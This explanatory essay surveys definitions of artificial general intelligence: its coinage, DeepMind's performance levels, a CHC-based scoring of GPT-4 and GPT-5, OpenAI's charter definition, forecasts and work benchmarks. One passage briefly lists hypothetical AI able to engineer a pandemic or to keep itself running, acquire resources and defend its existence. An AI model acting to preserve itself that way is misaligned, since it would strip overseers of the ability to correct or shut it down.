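# Definitions of AGI, and whether a system able to end humanity must count as one

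## What the term AGI was coined for, and what is now disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad rather than single-purpose competence. People who use the term agree on little else, and differ over how broad the competence has to be, how good, and how to measure it. The definition matters now because AI companies name AGI as their goal, forecasters publish dates for it, and some government strategies mention it. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition. According to Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, only about one person in ten knows what the letters stand for, and even at the biggest AI conference only about seven in ten seemed to know.

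### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper that Mark Gubrud wrote at the University of Maryland for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned of an arms race in AI that could run factories and armies, and in machines that could build things, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. The paper defines AGI as AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. Such systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud focused on their ability to replace people, who limit how fast a country can arm because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to be herded into senseless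 wars. He also doubted that the human level would be much of a landmark, since he thought AI would develop in unexpected forms and bypass it.

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to popularize "AGI", had not heard of Gubrud's paper when he began using the term. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he explained that he found this title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, but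 that term implied that existing systems were weak. It also had a settled meaning in philosophy, where it referred to the claim that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

The term AGI was meant to contrast with narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small family of tasks. In a 2026 essay on the term, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives the examples of software that reads zip codes, spots credit card fraud or filters spam. Around 2000 nearly all working AI was narrow, and some researchers thought their field had lost its way. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov, and an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna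 Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on games. She notes that some of the work on games later helped the whole field.

On either account, the term described a direction for research. Nobody needed to say exactly where AGI began while every existing machine was far short of it.

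### Generality, performance and autonomy

Systems differ in how general they are, how well they perform, and how much they can do without supervision. These dimensions are separate, and much confusion comes from conflating them.

Generality is the range of tasks or situations that a system can handle. Performance is how well it handles them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but completely narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were barely articulate but could take on almost any topic. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing it. A thermostat is autonomous in a limited way, since it can run a house's heating all winter unattended, but nobody would call it intelligent for that.

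Definitions of AGI differ in how much autonomy they require. OpenAI's charter calls for "highly autonomous systems". Pennachin and Goertzel went much further, asking for a program that controls itself and has its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, put more weight on measurable performance at economically valuable work than on whether a system pursues goals by itself.

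Some scientists doubt that the "general" in AGI refers to anything. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. Different problems call for different abilities, and these can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, plan badly partly because they learn fast and flexibly. This is a serious objection to the idea of general intelligence as a single faculty that a machine either has or lacks. It is a weaker objection to generality in the sense of range, because one system can handle more kinds of task than another, however each works internally. Goertzel accepts that no real system will ever be totally general, and treats generality as a matter of degree.

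Superintelligence lies far along the performance dimension. In research usage, it means AI far more capable than the best humans in most or all fields. The idea is older than the term AGI. In 1964, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes the passage. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. In the same year as Gubrud's paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) supplied the modern definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every field, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skill.

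AGI in its older sense sets a lower bar than superintelligence, but writers often merge the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University Press, uses "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as two names for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains. A reader who uses AGI in that sense will naturally think it is further off and more alarming than someone who uses it to mean a machine of broad and middling competence would.

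### Why the definitions came apart

For a long time the differences between definitions did not seem to matter. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, or from preschooler to PhD, it would have met most of the definitions at about the same time. Instead, present systems have jagged capabilities, far exceeding people at some tasks and failing at others that people find easy.

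*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) shows how to measure this. The method is to subtract the human average from a model's test score, then divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Zero is then an average human result, and +1 is one standard deviation better. On a 2025 mathematics competition, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. Its result is therefore (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, or about the top 3% of expert contestants. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8, which gives −1.02, or about the bottom 16%.

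If these two tests covered all of intelligence, two definitions of AGI that sound nearly alike could still be met at different times. The first requires a machine's average result to be better than the human average, and the second requires it to beat the human average on every test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose two results average 0.49, meets only the first definition. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, meets both, with results of 2.29 and 0.47. The gap here is one model, but it could be much longer with thousands of tasks, some of which machines still do badly.

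Both models are old by now, and Morris and colleagues chose the tests only to illustrate the method. Two tests are too few to show that the unevenness is fading, even though the profile in their example grew smoother from one model to the next. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives reasons to expect AI to stay extremely uneven. Some people include the unevenness in their definition of AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in 2026 that AGI would come within a couple of years and would "still" be jagged. He expected its minimum level of ability to be high on almost any intellectual task that people do at a computer.

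Forecast dates can differ widely depending on the target. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Not all of this 69-year gap comes from the difference in definition. Full automation also requires employers to install the machines, and the wording of a question can by itself move the answers by ten or fifteen years. The RAND report (language models drafted most of its text, under human direction) also finds that people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different dates, so agreeing on what AGI means would remove only part of the disagreement.

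### What a definition has to decide

The fullest classification of definitions of AGI and human-level AI is in *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), a paper at the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society. The paper notes that "intelligence", like "health", both describes a thing and praises it, so anyone who defines it has to decide what is worth praising. It then sorts the definitions by the choices their authors made.

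Definitions differ on whether to count only work that someone would pay for. OpenAI's charter does, as did the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who proposed in 2005 to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Definitions also differ on whether the machine must act in the physical world. The "coffee test" of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires it to walk into an ordinary American home and make a pot of coffee, whereas a well-known 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind leaves physical tasks out. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would continue to have trouble handling objects.

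Authors also disagree over whether only results matter or whether the machine must reach them in a humanlike way, perhaps even consciously. They disagree over whether to compare it with one person or with the combined ability of many, and over whether intelligence is only skill at reaching given goals or includes judging which goals are worth having. Some insist on a measurable definition. Some look for a machine counterpart to the "g factor" in psychology, a statistical summary of the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Most people who use the term AGI require generality, but Bostrom denies that a system needs it to match or exceed human intelligence. Finally, someone has to choose which tasks matter. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, they admitted that the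 models were poor at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. They had therefore ranked those skills as less important, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that they never said why.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that all of these are choices about values, even where they look technical. That seems right, though some of the choices also have practical reasons behind them, since results are easier to check than inner workings. They also remark, more usefully, that the best vocabulary for assessing risks need not be the best one for measuring progress.

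The purposes show in who favours what:

- Cognitive scientists and some laboratories define AGI by human abilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks of it as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.
- Companies and forecasters tend to define it by paid work, as OpenAI's charter and the RAND report do.
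- Theorists often look to learning. For the AI researcher François Chollet it is a system that can efficiently pick up new skills outside its training data.
- Parts of the AI safety community care most about danger. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists among the events worth forecasting a "point of no return", the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much.

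The groups overlap, and one organisation may use several definitions. OpenAI, for example, has elsewhere described AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

### Definitions and conditions

Danger is an odd item in that list, because a machine's being dangerous might be a sign that it is AGI without being what the word means. The distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions helps here. A necessary condition is something a thing must have in order to count, while a sufficient condition is enough to make it count. A working heart is necessary for being physically fit, but plenty of unfit people have one. Winning an Olympic marathon is sufficient, since nobody unfit could do it, but it is not necessary, because most fit people never will. A doctor who defined fitness as winning marathons would have misunderstood the word, even though every marathon winner is fit.

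An AGI that is not general would refute the claim that generality is necessary for AGI, while a system that has some power but is not AGI would refute the claim that the power is sufficient. A full definition has to withstand both kinds of counterexample, since its conditions taken together must be necessary and sufficient. The extinction criterion holds that software able to cause human extinction even against resistance is thereby AGI. This is only a sufficient condition, so a harmless AGI would not refute it.

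Three questions follow. The first is what AGI should mean, given that it could be defined by human abilities, paid work or learning. The second is whether any system able to end humanity must count as AGI. The third is whether anyone still needs the term. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) leaves AGI undefined because its meaning is in dispute. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022 and would rather people named the particular milestone they had in mind.

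## AGI as matching the range of human cognitive abilities

People are the only known example of general intelligence, so one natural way to define AGI is as a machine that matches them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) follows this reasoning by listing human cognitive abilities and checking a machine against the whole list. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician but could not remember yesterday's conversation would fail.

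Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel similarly described AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) points out that this description does not specify which tasks or which people.

### Levels of performance, narrow and general

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. They wanted to define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. A capable system would count even if nobody had deployed it, because laws or customs may keep it out of use. In their view, an AGI does not need a body, but it does need metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help. They also preferred a series of levels, like those engineers use for self-driving cars, to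 a single threshold.

The result is a grid. One column is for narrow systems, which do a clearly limited set of tasks, and the other is for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The rows are levels of performance, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists in its summary of the paper:

- Level 0, "No AI": ordinary software, such as a calculator.
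- Level 1, "Emerging": equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Level 2, "Competent": at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, so at least as good as half of them.
- Level 3, "Expert": at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Virtuoso", which Morris and colleagues later renamed "Exceptional": at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "Superhuman": better than every human.

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question. To rate a machine's written English, one compares it only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better or worse on the rest.

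In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. That made them "Emerging AGI", which is Level 1 in the general column. No system was rated "Competent AGI". Some narrow systems ranked much higher, including AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which was at Level 4.

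Some people who seem to contradict each other about AGI are describing different levels of the grid. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that AGI had largely arrived, were describing Level 1, while OpenAI's charter describes something closer to Level 4. Morris and colleagues think most older ideas of AGI fit Level 2 best.

They call their placements approximate, though, and say that firm ones would need a standard set of tasks. They also give no number for "most". If it means just over half, a Competent AGI could be hopeless at two fifths of cognitive tasks. Level 2 is also harder to reach than "50th percentile" suggests, because the comparison group changes with every task. Someone who programmed as well as the median programmer, translated as well as the median translator and kept accounts as well as the median accountant would be exceptional, and Level 2 requires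 matching the relevant median on most tasks.

### Scoring machines on human mental tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they set out to measure it with a number. The 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the claims made for language models; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped put together the theory of intelligence used to produce the number.

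The theory, called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) after three psychologists, comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on another, a common ability probably lies behind both. More than a century of such studies has produced a map of abilities in three layers. The top layer is the general factor g, the middle layer holds broad abilities such as short-term memory or reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and the bottom layer has over 80 narrow ones, such as remembering arbitrary pairs of things. Most major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow this map, explicitly or not.

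McGrew's version has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and turned the rest into ten abilities for machines. They left out abilities such as touch and motor skill because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and only a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI. Each ability's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback on each attempt.

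| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
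| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

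GPT-5's worst result was a zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because users have to give the model the context again in every interaction. Its next lowest score was for speed. It read, wrote and calculated quickly, but it was slow with pictures and sounds. It got 4 points each for working memory, vision and retrieval. On retrieval it lost every point for accuracy, because it often made things up. GPT-4 had four zeros, in reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 19 of those points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing.

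These scores describe the AI of 2025 and earlier. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project web page still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. When they published the definition in October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

The definition is a list of tasks with no fixed set of questions, so anyone can score a newer model. A grader tries the model on the tasks, using the best tests available at the time, and judges whether it can do them. This makes the definition hard to game and slow to go out of date, but it also means two careful graders may give the same model different totals.

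The definition deliberately leaves out economic value and danger. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. They list several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic and one that can keep itself running indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A machine could therefore be extremely dangerous and still not count as AGI under their definition, for example because it has a poor memory.

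### When one ability is missing

Suppose a machine scores 100% on nine of the ten abilities and 0% on the last. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0%, because a single zero makes the product zero. How close the machine appears to be to AGI therefore depends on which mean is used.

This doesn't change the verdict of Hendrycks and colleagues, since both means reach 100% only when every ability does. It matters if someone lowers the threshold to 90% or uses the score to measure how far away AGI is. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this problem with the example of a machine that scores 90% in total but has no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

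Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants a stricter average. He argues that mental abilities depend on each other, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory, so excellence in one cannot make up for the absence of another. His method uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

mean(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities. With p = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. The lower p is, the more the weakest ability drags down the result. Fourati does not pick one value. He averages the results over every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues report.)

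Fourati's geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 depends on how he handles zeros. A single zero should make the mean 0%, so he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. If that number were a hundred times smaller, the 16% would become 10%. The 24% is less sensitive to this choice. Fourati supports it by noting that GPT-5 scored 10% to 18%, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. But there is no reason why a percentage of puzzles solved should equal a percentage of general intelligence, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

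The geometric mean also exaggerates. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0% to about 54%. A gain of that size seems too large for one mediocre new ability.

Both rules have a more basic problem when applied to people. A person blind from birth could not score more than 90% on this scale, and would score 0% under the geometric mean, yet nobody would say that such a person lacks general intelligence. So some gaps are compatible with general intelligence. A complete inability to form new memories may well be a more serious gap than blindness, because so much else depends on learning from experience. Deciding which gaps are more serious takes judgement about the particular abilities, which no averaging formula can replace.

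### Which human is the standard

Most adults cannot program, so a machine that could not write code would match the median adult at programming but be worse than everyone who programs. Anyone who says that AGI must be "human-level" therefore has to specify whether the comparison is with all adults or only with those who have the skill.

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a forum post, argues for defining AGI by what an average person can do. Some definitions require AGI to do anything a human can do at a computer. Since Einstein was a human, this literally requires genius in every field. No individual has ever had that, so the definition denies general intelligence to humans themselves. The author would call a machine AGI in the strong sense if it could do everything an average person can do on a computer, and would keep "superintelligence" for one that matches the best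 humans. The post also raises the practical concern that if the first named milestone is far beyond ordinary people, the public may not notice how fast AI is approaching it.

One commenter argued that most of what makes humanity powerful comes from abilities that most humans lack, and that people had spent the 15 years before language models reading that AGI might kill everyone. In the commenter's view, using the term for a much less dangerous system would mislead them. The author replied that those warnings were mainly about superintelligence. That is true of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but other writers have used the two terms interchangeably, and readers understandably connect AGI with danger.

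Another commenter proposed comparing a system with the median person after a month of training in the task. Few people know the rules of chess, but one would expect an AGI to play a passable game. The author accepted a version of this that allows whatever training the task calls for. It seems a better standard than the untrained average, because it does not depend on what people happen to have learned. But it would be very expensive to apply, since someone would have to train groups of volunteers in thousands of tasks.

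At the other extreme, a table of definitions in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* includes one that requires AGI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. AGI defined this way is hard to distinguish from superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose a standard in between, the well-educated adult. They exclude the combined knowledge of all educated adults, but a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, which a college degree does not guarantee. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and Morris, are more exact about whom they would test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, they propose a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. People and machines would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and a machine's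 score on each of ten mental faculties would be the percentage of people it beat. A machine above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would still want to investigate further before drawing conclusions. Far fewer than half of people are likely to be above the median on all ten, so even the lower standard requires more than an average person's abilities.

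Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, thinks the whole approach is confused. People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, so "human-level" has no fixed meaning. Even if it had one, humans are not general in any formal sense, because they are adapted to a narrow range of surroundings and fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as arithmetic with large numbers. Majumdar argues that a claim that a system is AGI has no definite meaning until somebody states the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of success, and the time and computing power allowed.

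His demand for explicit terms is reasonable, and the proposal by Burnell and colleagues partly meets it by specifying the sample of people and the test conditions. The point that humans are not truly general is weaker, because a machine with a person's range of abilities would be important whether or not that range is general in the mathematical sense.

### Equal weights and borrowed tests

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all ten abilities equally to reward breadth, though CHC theory does not imply equal weights and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half of its generality score to sensorimotor ability and half to the average of quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A program with perfect cognitive abilities but no body would score 50% on that scale and could score 100% on the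 equal-weight scale.

A respected psychological theory can only partly justify a definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests, what weights to use and where to set the pass mark. It asks anyone proposing an AGI score to disclose those decisions. If the pass mark is 100%, the weights do not affect whether a system passes, but the list of abilities still does. For example, adding sensorimotor skill would mean that no disembodied program could pass.

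It is also uncertain how much a human test reveals about a machine. A psychologist can infer something about a person's memory in general from how well they repeat a string of digits, because people who do well on this test tend to do well on similar ones. The same inference may fail for a machine, especially if its developers trained it on similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions and to treat success on any existing question set as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell and colleagues want secret questions, several formats for each ability and an independent auditor. They also criticize earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people. Their own framework is still mostly a plan, because they find large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning,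 social cognition and metacognition.

They concede that some features of human thought may not matter in a machine, and that machines may have mental processes that people lack. A list of human abilities leaves those processes out. This is a serious fault if the aim is to find out what the machine can do, but not if the aim is to find out whether it has the range of a person.

Researchers disagree about whether a system's tools should count towards its abilities. A chatbot that saves notes to a file and searches them later might well recall last week's shopping list. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as "capability contortions", which hide a weakness without fixing it. They expect stopgaps like feeding the model a very long text to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers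 often keep the parts secret and people will use the whole system anyway. They admit that this is a bit like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing systems on tasks that last for weeks would settle much of this disagreement, because a system that relies on notes should fall behind if notes are a poor substitute for memory. If it keeps up, it is hard to identify an ability it lacks.

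*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues also leaves unclear whether performing well on assigned tasks is enough. A system that scored 100% on their tests might still do nothing useful if left alone, and people who think of AGI as an independent worker would not accept it as AGI.

### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and that a simple division into narrow and general systems is too coarse for forecasting what an AI system will do to society. Morris and colleagues have six levels of performance but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make generality a scale of its own, separate from how autonomous a system is, how complex its goals are and how much it can affect its surroundings:

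- G.0: it cannot perform a task in any domain.
- G.1: it masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the skill even to similar ones.
- G.2: it masters a family of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works across several domains that call for different abilities, such as language and logic.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

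They put AlphaGo at G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5, which could translate, give advice and look things up, at G.3. The scale can show a move from several domains to most of them, which would not appear in the two columns of Morris and colleagues.

This scale also has weaknesses. The number of domains a system covers depends on how they are divided. Someone who counts law, medicine and accountancy separately will get a different total from someone who counts them all as reading and reasoning. The steps also don't specify how well a system must perform. "Mastery" and "operating successfully" could mean anything from passable to superb, so the scale needs to be paired with something like the percentiles of Morris and colleagues. Finally, anyone who wants a yes or no answer still has to choose which step counts as AGI. A machine that could handle most but not all human cognitive domains would qualify if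 the threshold were G.4, but not if it were G.5.

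## AGI as doing most paid human work

Many people who use the term AGI care mainly about which jobs a machine can do. Tests of human mental abilities don't measure that, so these people define AGI by paid work. The best-known definition of this kind, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Along with this definition, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to judge how close a rival was to AGI, and nearly every word of the definition is open to dispute.

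### What OpenAI's words require

"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that works well only when a skilled person divides the job into steps and checks each one. The phrase must still allow some supervision, because human employees have managers too. The Charter does not specify how much.

"Outperform" means doing better than people, so equalling them is not enough. The word does not specify which people, or whether "better" refers to quality, speed or cost. A translation program that is a thousand times cheaper than a professional could take most of the market even if its translations were slightly worse. Whether it outperforms the professional depends on which measure is used. Fortune (2025) loosely paraphrased OpenAI's definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That version is easier to meet because a system only has to equal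 people and does not have to do physical work.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but it could be half of all jobs, hours or pay. Suppose a small economy consists of 60 cleaners who earn $20,000 a year and 40 lawyers who earn $80,000. The cleaners earn $1.2 million in total and the lawyers $3.2 million. A machine that outperformed all the lawyers and none of the cleaners would cover 40% of the jobs but 73% of the pay, so it would be AGI if "most" refers to pay but not if it refers to jobs.

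"Economically valuable" work excludes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. On a literal reading, the machine needs a body for much of the work that counts, because it includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

OpenAI's definition also uses the plural "systems", so a thousand narrow programs, one for each trade, could meet it if together they outperformed people at most paid work. OpenAI surely had something more general in mind, but its definition describes what a general system could achieve without mentioning generality.

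### Related definitions and their forecast dates

METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that tests AI systems, reserves the term for AI that takes over nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last for months. Surveys of AI researchers ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", machines that outperform humans at every task. This is much more demanding than OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform humans at only "most" work.

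"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect rather than its abilities. METR explains that the term means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has similarly proposed economic growth of 10% a year as a test for AGI. At that rate an economy doubles in about seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

Ordinary economic statistics can show whether AI has met a definition based on effects, but only after the change has happened, which is too late for anyone who wants to prepare. The effects also depend on more than the AI, including laws, investment and the supply of electricity. A narrow system that only designed very cheap power stations might transform the world, while a fully general one would not if its owner kept it in a laboratory.

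Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how it is defined. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the "first general AI system", a harder target that includes robotics, for October 2032. Both dates come from the same site in the same month, so the difference in definition probably explains most of the four-year gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition of AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). To qualify, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. A system that beat nearly everyone at 95% of office jobs would fail this test, although many people would say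 that it met OpenAI's definition for non-physical work. The institute surveyed different people from those on Metaculus, though, so the definition may not explain the whole difference of 15 years or more.

Differences between forecasts for similar milestones should be interpreted cautiously. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour were 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, but respondents were told to consider whether the machines were feasible and to ignore adoption. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every task should be able to do every job. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from how people react to the words "task" and "labour" rather than from a real difference between the two targets.

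Forecasts also change a lot when the definition stays the same. In the single year since the previous survey, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

### How much paid work AI can do

OpenAI's own attempt to measure paid work is GDPval, a test named after gross domestic product and introduced in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). Its tasks come from 44 occupations. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, which include making spreadsheets and slide decks from reference files. Evaluators then rated each model's work as better than, as good as or worse than a professional's.

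In the first results, which Gizmodo reported, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the professional on 47.6% of 220 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so on 38.8% and its older GPT-4o on 12.4%. In later results, the best model reached roughly 74%.

GDPval tests only part of what a job involves, so a high score doesn't establish that a system can do "most economically valuable work". The person who writes the task has already decided what needs doing and collected the files. Ties with human work also count as successes, whereas the definition requires a system to "outperform" humans.

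The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is closer to a real job. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI says the median project took a person about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. In one project, the client wants a computer model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold.

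An AI system gets the client's brief and files for a freelance project and has to deliver the finished work. Human judges compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The score is the share of projects on which the AI system's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The Center for AI Safety tested models in July 2026 for *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Each model had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the most expensive model. A second AI agent criticised the work so that the model could revise it.

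| Date | Best model | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

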